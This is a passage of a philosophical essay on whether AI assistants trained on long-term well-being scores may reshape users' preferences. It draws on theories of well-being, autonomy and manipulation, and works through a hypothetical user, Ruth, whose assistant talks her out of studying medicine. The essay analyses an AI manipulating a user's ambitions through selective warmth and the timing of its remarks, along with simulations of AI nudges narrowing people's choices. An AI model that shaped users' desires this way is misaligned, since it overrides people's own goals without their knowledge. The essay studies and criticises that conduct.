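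Developers can turn delayed outcomes into a training signal in several ways. The least demanding is to score single replies for habits that psychologists link to well-being, such as helping someone live with uncertainty instead of resolving it too soon. A more demanding method is to train a model to predict from part of a conversation how things will turn out, then use its predictions as rewards. The most demanding is to follow up with people and favour whole conversations that led to less regret or greater clarity. Anderson and colleagues don't commit to one theory of well-being, and they suggest established questionnaires, such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale, for studying the results.

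Much of this would protect someone like Ruth. If the assistant had to say openly that it thought she should stay in teaching, and why, she could argue with it. Auditors could check its behaviour against a published objective, and they might notice that teachers who used the mode kept losing interest in other careers. The proposal also calls for training that treats users' agency as a separate target and sets explicit limits on manipulation.

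The outcome measures are still the weak point, since Ruth's assistant would do well on both regret and progress. The predictive model also closely resembles the one that steered her. Her right to overrule the assistant would help only with advice she recognised as advice. She might well have opted in, because she wanted help becoming a doctor. Anderson and colleagues concede that an opt-in mode can still be paternalistic, since defaults, labels and interface design can steer people, and they want audits of these too. Such audits could show whether people entered the mode freely, but not whether it had changed the standard by which they later judged it.

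### Advice without lasting gains

The proposal assumes that today's assistants influence people without doing them much good. The best evidence for this is *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), a randomised trial with a representative sample of 2,302 people in the UK. Participants answered questions about their mood and well-being, then talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, with GPT-4o under one of eight sets of instructions that varied how cautious, practical and personalised its advice was. A control group talked about hobbies and interests. About 95% of participants came back two to three weeks later.

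By then, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group, whose chatbot also gave advice, but less of it. People followed high-stakes advice about as often as trivial advice. Giving the chatbot personal details about the user raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%.

The researchers combined ten questionnaires into a single well-being score. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower than those who had discussed hobbies, relative to their starting scores (95% interval 0.15 to 0.03 lower). At the follow-up, the difference was 0.02, indistinguishable from zero, and both groups had roughly returned to their starting scores. Users of the personalised chatbot scored slightly higher at follow-up than those whose chatbot knew nothing about them, but no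 higher than people who had talked about hobbies. People who followed advice reported larger gains in well-being, but this was equally true of advice about hobbies. People who are ready to make changes may simply both follow advice and feel better.

A welfarist can fairly say that these results count against today's assistants, since people acted on the advice and got no lasting benefit from it. The results are weaker evidence about an assistant trained on long-term outcomes, because the trial didn't include one. Three weeks is also a short time to benefit from career advice. The control group also talked to a chatbot, so the trial doesn't show how either group would have fared without one.

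The advice-following figures also need some caution, because participants reported their own behaviour. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) gave participants a chance of winning £97 and had them choose how much they would keep and how much would go to a malaria charity. They preferred the AI's advice to another person's, but neither changed what they did. One donation is very different from a personal problem, but the result suggests that how much people like advice may not be a reliable measure of its influence.

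Longer use may matter more than any single conversation. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. How competent, useful and close people found the chatbot depended more on repeated use than on whether it had personal information about them. A company that trains on users' later reports would have to separate the assistant's benefits from the effect of familiarity on those reports.

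Some software built specifically for well-being seems to help a little. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a randomised trial of an app for university students. Over time, students who used the app did better than the control group on positive mood, loneliness and belonging. The standardised effects on loneliness and belonging were only 0.03 and 0.04, so the trial modestly supports the idea that a system can do people good when its makers aim to.

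### The experience machine

Robert Nozick's *experience machine* is the best-known objection to the idea that a good life is one that feels good. The machine gives you whatever experiences you find most valuable, such as writing a great novel or bringing about world peace. You don't know you are in it, and it never breaks down. Nozick thought plugging in for life would be a mistake, because we want to do things, not just to have the experience of doing them.

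Hedonists reply that our reluctance to plug in to Nozick's machine helps us get pleasure but doesn't show that anything else matters. People tend to get more pleasure from caring about novels and friendships for their own sake than from pursuing pleasure directly, so we would feel reluctant to plug in even if only pleasure mattered. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes this defence seriously and warns against dismissing hedonism because of the machine alone. Desire and objective-list theorists don't need the defence. They can agree with Nozick, since someone in the machine never writes the novel she wanted to write and has no real friends. The machine is therefore a problem for hedonism but not for every version of the view that well-being is what matters.

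Ruth lives outside the machine, with real pupils and a real department. But the company couldn't detect this from its score, because a person in the machine would cheerfully report a 10. Whatever theory of well-being its executives hold, a company that trains only on reported satisfaction gives no weight to goods that don't affect the report.

### Sour grapes

In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the story to ask why we should measure a society by how well it satisfies people's wants, if those wants have shrunk to fit what people can get. He distinguished these *adaptive preferences*, which form without the person noticing, from tastes that people deliberately cultivate for what they can have. The economist Amartya Sen argued that people who are deprived for a long time often learn to be content with very little, so their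 satisfaction hides how badly off they are. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum listed capabilities, including bodily health and practical reason, that a society should secure for everyone, whatever people have learned to do without.

Each kind of welfarist has a reply. A hedonist says that contentment counts wherever it comes from, but that ending someone's deprivation will usually make her happier still. An informed-desire theorist can point to a monk who entered a monastery as a small child and stays because he has no idea what life as a cook or gardener would be like. His choice tells us little about what is best for him. Objective-list theorists can agree with Nussbaum completely. All of them can add that adaptation is often good for people. A pianist who loses the use of a hand and comes to love conducting isn't deceiving herself, and she is better off than if she had stayed frustrated.

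The last reply would cover Ruth if medicine had been hopeless. Her ambition was only difficult, though, and the company's figures show how little that distinction affects the score. With a probability $p$ of qualifying, pursuing medicine gives an average score of

$$8.5p+5.5(1-p)=5.5+3p$$

If Ruth keeps her ambition, she would rate the alternative, a school job, at 6.0, so applying gives the higher score whenever her chance of qualifying is above about 17%. But she would rate the job at 7.6 if she stopped caring about medicine, and applying beats that only if her chance is above 70%. If her chance is between those figures, a friend who took her ambition as given would tell her to apply, while an assistant trained on the score would do better by talking her out of wanting to. Ruth's chance was 30%, so her case differs from Elster's fable, in which the fox can't reach the grapes.

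### A pill that replaces what a person loves

The philosopher Richard Arneson described a harder case. A man loves his spouse, his family and friends, philosophy and mountain biking. Someone offers him a pill that will painlessly remove these attachments and give him new tastes that are easier to satisfy, such as a taste for mindless work and television. He would have been highly satisfied without the pill, but taking it will make him more satisfied over the rest of his life. Unlike the experience machine, the pill doesn't deceive him. He really will get what he then wants, so the case troubles many desire theorists as well as hedonists. John Rawls complained that theories favouring this sort of exchange treat us as "bare persons", ready to give up any loyalty for a more satisfying life.

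Some welfarists accept the conclusion. They say the man will be better off, and that his horror at the pill is one of the attitudes it would remove. Most prefer to explain why nobody should slip it into his coffee. His spouse and friends would suffer, and if people drugged one another for their own good, they would soon have very little trust in each other. These are good reasons, and they apply to companies too. But they imply that secretly giving him the pill would be a kindness to him if it did less harm to other people and to trust, and many people deny that.

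Others revise the theory of well-being. One proposal is that we benefit people by satisfying the desires they already have, not by creating new desires and satisfying those. Under this rule, the man's new love of television does nothing to make up for losing everything he cares about now, and the assistant would get no credit for Ruth's contentment as head of science. But people's desires also change as they grow up. If the rule were applied strictly, a parent would get no credit for introducing a child to music, because the child had no desire to play until the lessons began.

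Objective-list theorists can say that the man's marriage and philosophy were worth more than his television. That reply works because Arneson chose such unimpressive replacements. If the pill had given him an equally loving marriage and a passion for astronomy, he would be no worse off on their view, and Ruth's situation is closer to that case. A welfarist who still thinks something went wrong can put autonomy on the list, as some already do, and count the assistant's influence as a harm to Ruth. However, a large enough gain elsewhere could outweigh that harm, so this welfarist's objection would weaken if Ruth had later reported 9.5 instead of 7.6.

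## The view that choices must be a person's own

Many people who object on Ruth's behalf would object just as much if she had gone on to report 9.5, because they think a good result doesn't make up for someone else having directed her life. They care about autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* distinguishes freedom, which concerns a person's ability to act, from autonomy, which concerns whether the desires that move her are independent and authentic. Ruth was free throughout, since her options stayed open, so the dispute is about whether her wish to run a science department is really hers.

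Prunkl (2022), in *Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence*, treats both as parts of autonomy and calls them *authenticity* and *agency*. She thinks the distinction explains why policy documents on AI recommend such different measures to protect autonomy. Rules against manipulation protect authenticity, while rules that keep humans in charge of decisions, such as giving a passenger authority over a driverless car, protect agency. Ruth made every decision herself, so a rule that humans must stay in charge would not have helped her.

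### Wanting what one wants to want

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known account of what makes a desire a person's own in "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971). The account relies on one kind of meta-preference, the *second-order volition*, in which someone wants a particular desire to be the one that moves her to act. A psychologist who treats addicts might want to feel a craving for a drug, to understand her patients, without wanting the craving to make her take it. Her wish to feel the craving is not a second-order volition. On Frankfurt's account, people have free will when they are free to have the will they want.

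Frankfurt describes three addicts. The first hates his addiction, and when he gives in to the craving he acts against his own will. The second, whom Frankfurt calls a *wanton*, doesn't care which of his desires moves him. The third is glad to be an addict. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon explains that Frankfurt thinks this willing addict acts freely but still lacks free will, because the craving would move him anyway and it is only a coincidence that he wants it to.

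Ruth passes this test. She wants to run the department and is glad that she wants to. She is also unlike the willing addict, because her liking for the job wouldn't overpower her if she came to disapprove of it. She has the will she wants, just as she did when she wanted to be a doctor.

### Manipulating the endorsement

A person's state of mind can be written as a pair, with what she wants first and what she wants to want second. Ruth began at (doctor, doctor) and ended at (teacher, teacher). Frankfurt's test goes wrong because it checks only whether the two entries match, and they match both times. She would have failed only in between, at (teacher, doctor), if one day in February she had noticed herself looking forward to the school job and wished that she weren't. Frankfurt could then have said that the new desire was not truly hers.

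An assistant could make her pass the endorsement test by reviving her old ambition or by changing what she wants to want. Someone at odds with herself is probably less satisfied than someone at peace, and the company's model predicts a higher score for a contented head of science than for an aspiring doctor. A system trained on that score therefore has an incentive to change what she wants to want. Once it has done so, the endorsement test no longer detects the manipulation.

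Frankfurt saw this consequence and accepted it. He wrote in 1975 that how a person came to identify with her desires is irrelevant to whether she acts freely. He later wrote that someone could be responsible for her conduct even if a manipulator had given her a whole new character. This view has some merit, since everyone's character has causes outside her, and we don't usually ask for a person's full history before we treat her choices as her own. But Frankfurt was largely concerned with moral responsibility. We can hold Ruth responsible for how she runs her department and still think that somebody wronged her in bringing her to run it that way.

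Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, raised a different problem for Frankfurt. If a desire isn't mine until I endorse it, and the endorsement is only another desire, then the endorsement seems to need endorsing too, without end. Frankfurt had said that a "decisive commitment" stops the series, but Watson called this arbitrary. Peeters, in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, reports that Frankfurt conceded in 1988 that the idea was "terribly obscure". Frankfurt later suggested that a person identifies with a desire when she is satisfied with it, meaning that she has no interest in changing it. Peeters thinks that these later attempts end the regress but still don't explain what makes someone a person. They also make it easier for desires shaped by Ruth's assistant to count as her own, because a system that makes people content will often leave them with no interest in changing.

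Watson's own account replaces Frankfurt's layers of desire with a distinction between wanting and valuing. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet without seeing anything good in it. For Watson, people act unfreely when their own motives stop them from getting what they most value. This fits someone who keeps scrolling at two in the morning while thinking she ought to be asleep, but it doesn't fit Ruth, who now thinks running a department is the more worthwhile life. The assistant changed what she values along with what she wants, so she still wants what she values.

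### How the desire came about

*Disputing Autonomy* (2008) calls theories like Frankfurt's *structural* and contrasts them with *procedural* theories, which also consider how a person arrived at her present state of mind. Gerald Dworkin (1981), in *The Concept of Autonomy*, holds that a person is autonomous only if she identifies with the influences that motivate her and the process of identification meets "certain procedural constraints". Christman (1991), in *Liberalism and Individual Positive Freedom*, quotes a version in which nothing may make that process "in some way alien to the individual". Philosophers call this condition *procedural independence*, and hypnotic suggestion is one influence that violates it.

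Dworkin's condition focuses on the eight months of conversation, where the trouble in Ruth's case lies. But we can apply it only if we already know which influences make the process alien. The assistant's remark that many applicants sit the entrance exam twice was true and relevant, and a good careers adviser might have made it. Mentioning tuition fees at the end of a bad week looks worse, because the timing exploits her low mood. A defender of the assistant can accept Dworkin's condition and still deny that any of the assistant's influences were alien.

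Christman tries to settle the matter by asking what the person herself would think of the process. He imagines a woman whose culture has taught her that women should be nothing but humble companions to their husbands. She moves to a country full of opportunities, turns them all down and stays with a husband who abuses her. He tells her she can leave whenever she likes, so only her own desires hold her back. Christman thinks she is unfree because her upbringing never let her weigh her emerging values against reasonable alternatives.

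On his account, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she meets four conditions:

- She was in a position to reflect on the process that produced the desire.
- She did not resist that process when she attended to it, or would not have resisted had she attended to it.
- Her lack of resistance did not come from anything that inhibits self-reflection, such as drugs or emotional stress, unless she had chosen to expose herself to it with a clear head.
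- Her reflection and the resulting desires are minimally rational. Among other things, she doesn't rely on inconsistencies or mistakes in logic.

Ruth fails the first condition. She can remember the conversations, but she couldn't have known why the assistant was warm about teaching and brisk about medicine. Training had made it so because teachers who lose interest in medicine report higher scores. She probably fails the second condition as well. If someone had shown her this explanation in the third month, she would very likely have stopped asking the assistant about her career. The assistant also brought up fees at the end of a bad week, when she was under the emotional stress that Christman lists as an obstacle to reflection.

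Christman can reach this verdict without condemning the result, because he says the person must judge the process that produced a desire, not the desire itself. None of us approves in advance of falling in love with a particular person, and a desire can be autonomous even if we wouldn't have wanted it beforehand. This matters for Ruth because almost any change of ambition looks bad to someone who still holds the old one. If she had given up medicine after a week of shadowing a doctor, she could have seen what was changing her mind and let it happen.

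### Which Ruth should judge?

Ruth's opinion of the process may change along with her ambition, which is a difficulty for Christman. In the third month she would have been indignant. Two years later, given the full explanation, she might shrug and say that it all worked out. Christman's conditions mostly concern what she would have done while the desire was developing. But when he discusses his own upbringing, he asks whether, looking back, he would want those practices to have shaped him.

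A more thorough assistant could exploit this. Besides promoting teaching, it could spend the eight months praising people who let a trusted adviser steer them. Ruth would then approve of the whole history when she learned it. Christman requires that nothing inhibit her reflection, but this assistant might encourage her to reflect a great deal, always with the values it had helped to give her. He also says that people must make these judgements free from manipulation. That would rule out this assistant, but applying the condition requires an independent account of manipulation, which Christman lacks, as Dworkin did.

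We could avoid the problem by asking Ruth at the start which ways of changing her ambitions she would accept. But this would give her earlier self authority over all her later selves, including one who had legitimately learned to trust advisers more.

Prunkl builds on a later version of Christman's theory, which holds that a desire is authentic if the person wouldn't feel alienated from it after critical reflection. She argues that users' behaviour can't show whether a system is manipulative, and that someone needs to test whether users endorse their decisions after reflecting on them. If the company only asked Ruth to think her decision over, she would endorse it. The test would be far more informative if the company first told her how it had trained the assistant and how this had affected her conversations with it. Even then, her endorsement would count for less if the assistant had shaped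 the standards by which she judged her decision.

Critics have a more general objection to historical theories. Imagine that Ruth has a colleague who lost interest in medicine on a hospital ward, but whose mind is now exactly like Ruth's, with the same desires, reasons and ability to reconsider. Christman may have to say that only one of them is autonomous. A historical theorist can reply that a life includes its past, and that a banknote can be forged even if it looks exactly like a real one.

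Childhood is a problem for historical theories too, because nobody agrees to their own upbringing. Christman assumes that the adults he discusses were not manipulated as children, and admits that this is "a highly artificial assumption". The assumption matters less in Ruth's case than in many others, because she was an adult with a settled ambition when the assistant began to influence her.

### Options and relationships

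In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz describes an autonomous person as part author of her own life. She needs the mental abilities to plan it, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation. Raz illustrates the need for options with a man who has fallen into a pit and will never get out. The man has enough food and can think independently, but he is not autonomous because he can decide only such things as whether to scratch his ear or go to sleep.

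Ruth had plenty of options, so the question in her case is whether she chose independently. Raz observed that manipulation, unlike coercion, doesn't reduce a person's options but distorts how she makes decisions and forms preferences. This fits Ruth closely if the assistant manipulated her, which its defenders would deny. Critics of Raz usually object to a different part of his view, that autonomy is valuable only when people use it to pursue worthwhile things. They worry about who gets to decide what is worthwhile.

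Feminist philosophers developed *relational* theories partly because a theory about individual minds can miss the effects of oppression. Andrea Westlund asks whether a person is ready to answer for her commitments when someone challenges them. Ruth is ready to do so because she can give a sceptical friend good reasons for liking her job. Marina Oshana asks instead whether a person's relationships leave her in control of her life. On her view, Christman's subservient wife would lack autonomy even if she had carefully examined and approved of her upbringing, because her husband would still have power over her.

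Oshana's verdict on Ruth depends on facts the example leaves open, such as how heavily Ruth relies on the assistant and whether anyone else gives her advice. Critics say that such theories show too little respect for people who knowingly choose a life of obedience, such as nuns. *Autonomy, Agency, and Responsibility* combines the approaches by requiring both procedural and substantive independence, so how Ruth changed and the circumstances she lives in would both matter.

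### Power that nobody checks

The political philosopher Philip Pettit would first consider the company. He argues that freedom is *non-domination*, meaning that a person is unfree if someone else has unchecked power to interfere in her choices, even if they never use it. His standard example is a slave whose kind master lets him do as he pleases. The slave is still unfree, because he needs his master's permission for everything he does.

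The company can change its assistant's training target whenever it likes, and so change the ambitions of the people who confide in the assistant. Ruth has no say in this and probably wouldn't notice. She is therefore under the company's power from the time she starts to rely on the assistant, whatever she later thinks of the outcome. Manipulating her into endorsing the outcome doesn't change this, just as persuading the slave to love his master wouldn't free him.

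*Agency and Inner Freedom* describes the related idea that a person lacks freedom when something else controls her without authorisation. It contrasts this with the idea that people govern themselves when their "true self" directs them. Appealing to authorisation has an advantage here, because we needn't decide whether the aspiring doctor or the head of science is the true Ruth. She asked for help with lesson plans and an entrance exam, but never authorised anyone to change her ambition.

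Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, applies the worry to an AI that acts in everyone's best interests. He imagines people handing over more and more decisions to it because their own choices turn out worse. Eventually humanity lives under something like a conservatorship, in which a guardian manages the affairs of an adult who can't. He thinks nothing could compensate for this loss. In support, he notes that slave owners in the American South defended slavery by saying that enslaved people were happy. He draws on Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, to reply that people without freedom can't be truly happy.

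Douglass was right about the slave owners, but Krook's argument doesn't help much with Ruth. If the objection to losing autonomy is that people are secretly unhappy, a welfarist can agree with it, and it doesn't apply to Ruth, who really is content. Pettit's version is stronger because it applies even if the slave is happy.

Critics of Pettit reply that unchecked power is everywhere. An old friend who knows Ruth's weak spots could steer her too, and no regulator oversees friendships. His theory also implies that Ruth would be just as dominated if the company had never used its power and the assistant had answered every question about medicine with perfect fairness. Pettit can therefore explain what is wrong with her position, but most people who object on her behalf also object to what happened during those eight months.

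These theories differ most clearly when we vary how thorough the assistant is. In the unfinished version in the table, Ruth wants the school job but wishes she didn't. In the original version, she is glad of her new preference but doesn't know how she acquired it. In the thorough version, she learns the whole history and approves, because the assistant has also changed her view of how people's preferences should form.

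| Is the new preference her own? | Unfinished | Original | Thorough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | No | Yes | Yes |
| Watson | No, if she still values medicine more | Yes | Yes |
| Dworkin | No | No, if the assistant subverted her judgement | No, if the assistant subverted her judgement |
| Christman | No | No | Yes, unless the assistant manipulated or impaired her reflection |
| Raz | No, if the assistant manipulated her | No, if the assistant manipulated her | No, if the assistant manipulated her |
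| Oshana | Depends on who controls her life | Depends on who controls her life | Depends on who controls her life |
| Pettit (is she free?) | No | No | No |

Manipulated choices pass Frankfurt's and Watson's tests more easily as the manipulation becomes more complete, so the tests are poor safeguards against a system that gets better at changing people as it trains.

### Agency as a separate goal

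Engineers who want to protect autonomy need something software can calculate. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew, 2023) makes one of the few concrete proposals. AI safety researchers often aim for *intent-aligned* systems, which try to do what their users want. Mitelut and colleagues think this isn't enough, because a system can also change what its users want. They complain that researchers' diagrams usually show human judgement with no arrows leading into it, as if nothing influenced it.

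Some who hold this view expect systems that aim to satisfy people's intentions to make those intentions simpler and more predictable, because such intentions are easier to satisfy. They don't expect people to notice, since people can still feel in control after they have lost it. They propose making the preservation of agency a separate objective, alongside whatever the user has asked for.

They measure a person's agency at time $t$ by adding up the value of the goals available to her:

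$$F_t=\sum_{i=1}^{k} f(g_{i,t})$$

Each $g_{i,t}$ is a goal that would promote her well-being. The function $f$ rates the goal by how much it would contribute to her long-term well-being and how able she is to achieve it. Suppose Ruth has only two goals, with medicine rated 4 and the school post rated 5, so $F$ is 9. Eight months later, medicine has fallen to 1 and the school post has risen to 9. $F$ is now 10, so by this measure the assistant has increased her agency.

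Mitelut and colleagues noticed that big gains on one goal could hide the loss of another. They therefore multiply each goal's new value by a weight that depends on the system's action $a$:

$$K'(F_t,a)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}U_i(a)\,f(g_{i,t+1})$$

The weight $U_i(a)$ is 1 if the goal's value has stayed the same or risen, and $\zeta_i$ if it has fallen. The paper doesn't give a value for $\zeta_i$. If it is 0.2, Ruth's total is $0.2\times1+9=9.2$, still more than she started with. If it is −3, the total is 6, and the assistant should not have changed her ambition.

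They say the penalty allows for the possibility that no economic gain could outweigh a loss of agency. That would require a negative $\zeta_i$, which would let the assistant score higher by destroying a goal than by damaging it, because the penalty multiplies whatever is left of the goal. If the assistant had destroyed medicine as a goal, the penalty would be $-3\times0=0$ and Ruth's total would go back up to 9. Basing the penalty on the value lost would fix this. With a penalty of 2 points for each point lost, Ruth's total would be $10-2\times3=4$, and it would drop to $9-2\times4=1$ if medicine disappeared.

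In the full proposal, the system chooses the action that maximises

$$E_{AI}(H_{eval}(a),I)+K^w(F_t,a)$$

Here $I$ is what the person intends, $H_{eval}(a)$ is how she would rate the action, and $E_{AI}$ is the system's estimate of how acceptable she would find it. The term $K^w$ adds up the penalised goals of everybody the action affects. Mitelut and colleagues accept that nobody could calculate this exactly, and suggest that systems check their actions against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in the meantime. Of the rights they list, the freedom to hold opinions without interference comes closest to covering Ruth, though applying it to her requires a broad reading.

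In part of the definition, "non-domination", a term borrowed from Pettit, means having several valuable goals to choose from. Pettit uses it to mean that nobody has unchecked power over the person. A company could offer Ruth twenty excellent careers and still have that power over her.

### Four options and a small nudge

Mitelut and colleagues also simulated how a well-meaning AI might reduce someone's options. In their simplest simulation, a person chooses among four options 10,000 times. One always gives a reward of 1. The others give 4 a quarter of the time, 10 a tenth of the time, and 100 one time in a hundred, so each is worth 1 on average. The person chooses at random, and an AI system estimates each option's value from the results. It uses temporal-difference learning, which here moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards each new reward. A single reward of 100 raises an estimate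 from near zero to about 10, and the estimate then falls until the next reward of 100.

Because the estimates fluctuate, the system tends to rank one option above the rest even though none is better. Averaged over ten runs, the four options ranked first 23%, 28%, 31% and 18% of the time. The system had no influence on the person at this stage.

Next, the researchers let the person's valuation of each option drift up or down under random outside influences, with no AI involved. Over 10,000 steps, the person still chose all four options about equally often.

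They then added an AI that recommended whichever option it expected the person to value most, and each recommendation made that option slightly more valuable to the person. Each nudge was only 1/200 the size of the random influences, but a single option still came to dominate the person's preferences, because nudges in the same direction add up while random ones largely cancel. The person also earned considerably more reward than without the AI, so a company that measured only reward would have counted this as a success.

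The researchers tried fixing the AI's estimate of the person's values at the start, so that it couldn't treat the effects of its own nudges as new information about her. This reduced the narrowing but didn't prevent it, because the AI kept nudging her. A hard limit on how far the AI could shift the value of any option preserved more variety in what the person valued and chose. The researchers call that result trivial, and they are right, because a cap on influence is almost certain to limit its effects. The simulations don't test the researchers' formula for agency, because they used the cap in its place.

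The simulations do show that a small influence can be enough once a loop is in place. A recommendation makes an option more attractive, which leads to more recommendations. But Mitelut and colleagues built this loop into the program. The AI doesn't discover that nudging works, so the results only weakly support their claim that intent-aligned systems converge on removing people's options. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's experiment, by contrast, the recommender had to learn for itself which influence would raise its reward. The simulated person in Mitelut and colleagues' work also never gets bored, asks a friend or becomes suspicious of hearing the same advice.

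The person in the model is what Frankfurt calls a wanton, someone with no preferences about her own preferences. The model therefore can't distinguish someone whom an AI has steered towards a single option from someone who has decided to devote herself to it. People often close off options deliberately. A violinist who practises six hours a day is giving up her chances of becoming a swimmer or a chemist, and a penalty for lost goals would count against an assistant that helped her.

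Ruth has the opposite problem, because she kept her options but lost interest in one of them. If $f$ depends only on how good a medical career would be for her and whether she could achieve it, medicine may score almost as highly when she stops wanting it as when she first asks about the exam. The formula would then give almost no loss. If $f$ also depended on how much she wants to be a doctor, the formula would give a large loss, but the loss would be just as large if she had changed her mind on a hospital ward.

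## The view that some influence is legitimate and some is manipulation

As a teacher, Ruth changes what her pupils want. If a pupil starts the year bored by cells and ends it hoping to study them, she has done her job well. Therapists help clients stop wanting to drink, and friends talk each other out of bad engagements. People who start from cases like these don't want to forbid AI systems from changing preferences, since the same rule would forbid good teaching. But they also deny that any change is acceptable as long as the person ends up better off. They want to know what distinguishes Ruth's influence on her pupils from the assistant's influence on Ruth.

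### What makes influence manipulative

Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from both rational persuasion and coercion, but many different tactics fall between the two. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), Irving can't persuade Tonya to do what he wants and isn't willing to force her. He could nag her, make her feel guilty, exaggerate the advantages, threaten to sulk, play on a fear, or lead her to doubt her own judgement. All of these seem manipulative, and each of the leading theories has trouble explaining at least one.

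Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2018), in *Online Manipulation*, hold that manipulation is hidden influence, which people don't notice and couldn't easily notice. Suppose a surgeon tells a patient that 90% of people survive an operation, knowing that the patient would be less likely to agree if told that 10% die. The patient knows that the surgeon is advising him but doesn't notice the effect of the wording. Ruth's assistant nearly counts as a manipulator on this account, because she could read every word it wrote but couldn't see the reason for its timing and warmth. It may not qualify, however, because Susser and colleagues require the hiding to be intentional, as Graff (2025) points out in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, and nobody set out to hide anything from Ruth.

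The account also misses some obvious manipulators, such as a teenager who nags his parents for a new phone without hiding what he is doing or why.

Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulators try to make people's beliefs, emotions or attention fall short of certain ideals. Beliefs should be true, emotions should suit the situation, and attention should go to what matters most for the choice. Iago manipulates Othello by giving him false beliefs and groundless suspicions. Ruth's assistant told her nothing false, so the charge of manipulation has to rest on how it affected her emotions and attention. Tuition fees are relevant to a decision about a medical degree, but a bad week at school is no reason to find them more daunting.

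That may be enough if the ideals are objective, as some philosophers think. Noggle's own version is about the ideals that the influencer accepts, and an assistant may not accept any. *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner, 2024) discusses his version as one such account. Anne Barnhill's version adds that the influence must work in ways that are usually against the person's self-interest, or probably are in the present case. A defender of the assistant could use this condition to argue that the assistant isn't manipulating Ruth, because the company's model predicts that she will be better off.

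According to another group of theories, manipulation bypasses or subverts reason. If a subliminal message could make people buy a cola without thinking, it would clearly bypass reason. But none of Irving's tactics bypasses thought entirely, and neither did Ruth's assistant. Counting every non-rational influence as manipulation would be too broad, because it would make dressing smartly for a date manipulative.

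Massimo Renzo (2025) has a better version, in which the manipulator uses a person's reason. The manipulator intentionally interferes with her efforts to respond to her reasons, so that she does either the wrong thing or the right thing for the wrong reason. This fits Ruth's case well, since she thought hard about her future for eight months, using considerations that the assistant had selected and timed. Even if the school job was the best choice for her, she may have chosen it for the wrong reasons. The difficulty, again, is that the definition requires the interference to be intentional.

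In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk rejects the theory that manipulation is hidden influence, because some manipulation is overt. He argues that manipulation is careless influence: a manipulator picks a method without caring whether it shows the other person any reason to think, feel or act as he wants. Klenk later preferred the word "indifference", because manipulators can be very careful people. One of his examples is sharing fake news. Someone who posts a story to show which group he belongs to picks it for that purpose, regardless of whether it gives his readers a reason to believe anything.

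This account gives the clearest case against Ruth's assistant. Its remark that many applicants sit the entrance exam twice was true and useful, but the assistant made it because similar remarks had raised the predicted score. The same could be true of its correct answer about the exam date. If training also kept correct answers only because they raised the score, the assistant was as indifferent to Ruth's reasons when it informed her as when it discouraged her. The account therefore does not easily explain what went wrong with her ambition in particular. It does suggest rewarding an assistant for giving people good reasons as well as for the outcomes they reach.

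Some philosophers doubt that manipulation can be defined. Shlomo Cohen (2025) thinks that a case is more manipulative the more it has of several features, which include getting into someone's head, exploiting psychological weaknesses, a lack of transparency, unwanted effects, and behaviour we wouldn't expect in the situation. Ruth's assistant has most of these, and the change it caused was certainly unwanted at first. But the assistant lacks another feature on Cohen's list, the intention to operate a person like a mechanism.

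Calling the assistant a manipulator wouldn't settle whether it did wrong, because few philosophers think manipulation is always wrong. Suppose Tonya has left an abusive partner and is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into staying away. Many people would say he did the right thing but should have used another method if he could. Renzo explains that the manipulation is still objectionable because Irving imposes his own end on Tonya, even though that end is for her to get what she wants. The assistant has a weaker excuse than Irving, because he protected a decision Tonya had already made, while the assistant undid one of Ruth's.

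*Autonomy and online manipulation* argues, against Susser and colleagues, that someone can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous. On this view, the claim that a manipulated person has lost autonomy needs separate evidence.

### Whether manipulation needs intent

Noggle, Renzo, and Susser and colleagues all require some kind of intention, but nobody at Ruth's company ever thought about teachers who want to be doctors. Graff describes a similar case on an invented social media site called Sharely. Alice scrolls past photos of her friends at parties and starts to feel that she stays in too much. She then sees an advertisement for a ticket seller and buys two tickets to see a band she vaguely likes. A learning algorithm chose what to show her. It earns reward when people stay on the site and click on advertisements, and it had learned that users like Alice tend to click on such advertisements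 after seeing such photos.

Graff looks for a manipulative intention in three places:

- *The company.* Most philosophers who have analysed group intentions reduce them to the intentions of individuals. We could instead infer a company's intentions from what it does and says, but companies control their statements too carefully for these to be good evidence.
- *Its employees.* A harm can be foreseeable for the company as a whole even if no single employee could have foreseen it, and nobody can intend what they couldn't foresee.
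- *The algorithm.* Whether software can have intentions is so disputed that Graff doesn't want to rest a case against harmful influence on it.

We could drop the requirement, but that also creates a problem. Suppose that instead of the advertisement, Alice gets a message from her friend Brandon, who invites her to the concert without knowing about her mood. She decides just as badly, yet nobody would call Brandon a manipulator.

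Pepp and colleagues (2022) suggest that influence is manipulation only if its tendency to affect people in that way partly explains why it happened. Brandon would have written even without that effect, but the feed looked as it did because feeds like that get clicks. By this test, a friend who happened to grumble about tuition fees at the end of Ruth's bad week didn't manipulate her, but the assistant may have.

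Graff broadly agrees, but worries that we often can't explain why a neural network produced a particular output. He therefore leaves open whether such influence is manipulation. On his *autonomy risk view*, influence is wrong if it predictably risks undermining someone's autonomy and the influencer could have refrained, unless something outweighs the wrong. This makes the fault a kind of negligence. The view fits the case of Ruth's company, which could have learned from its own model that people score higher once they give up difficult ambitions.

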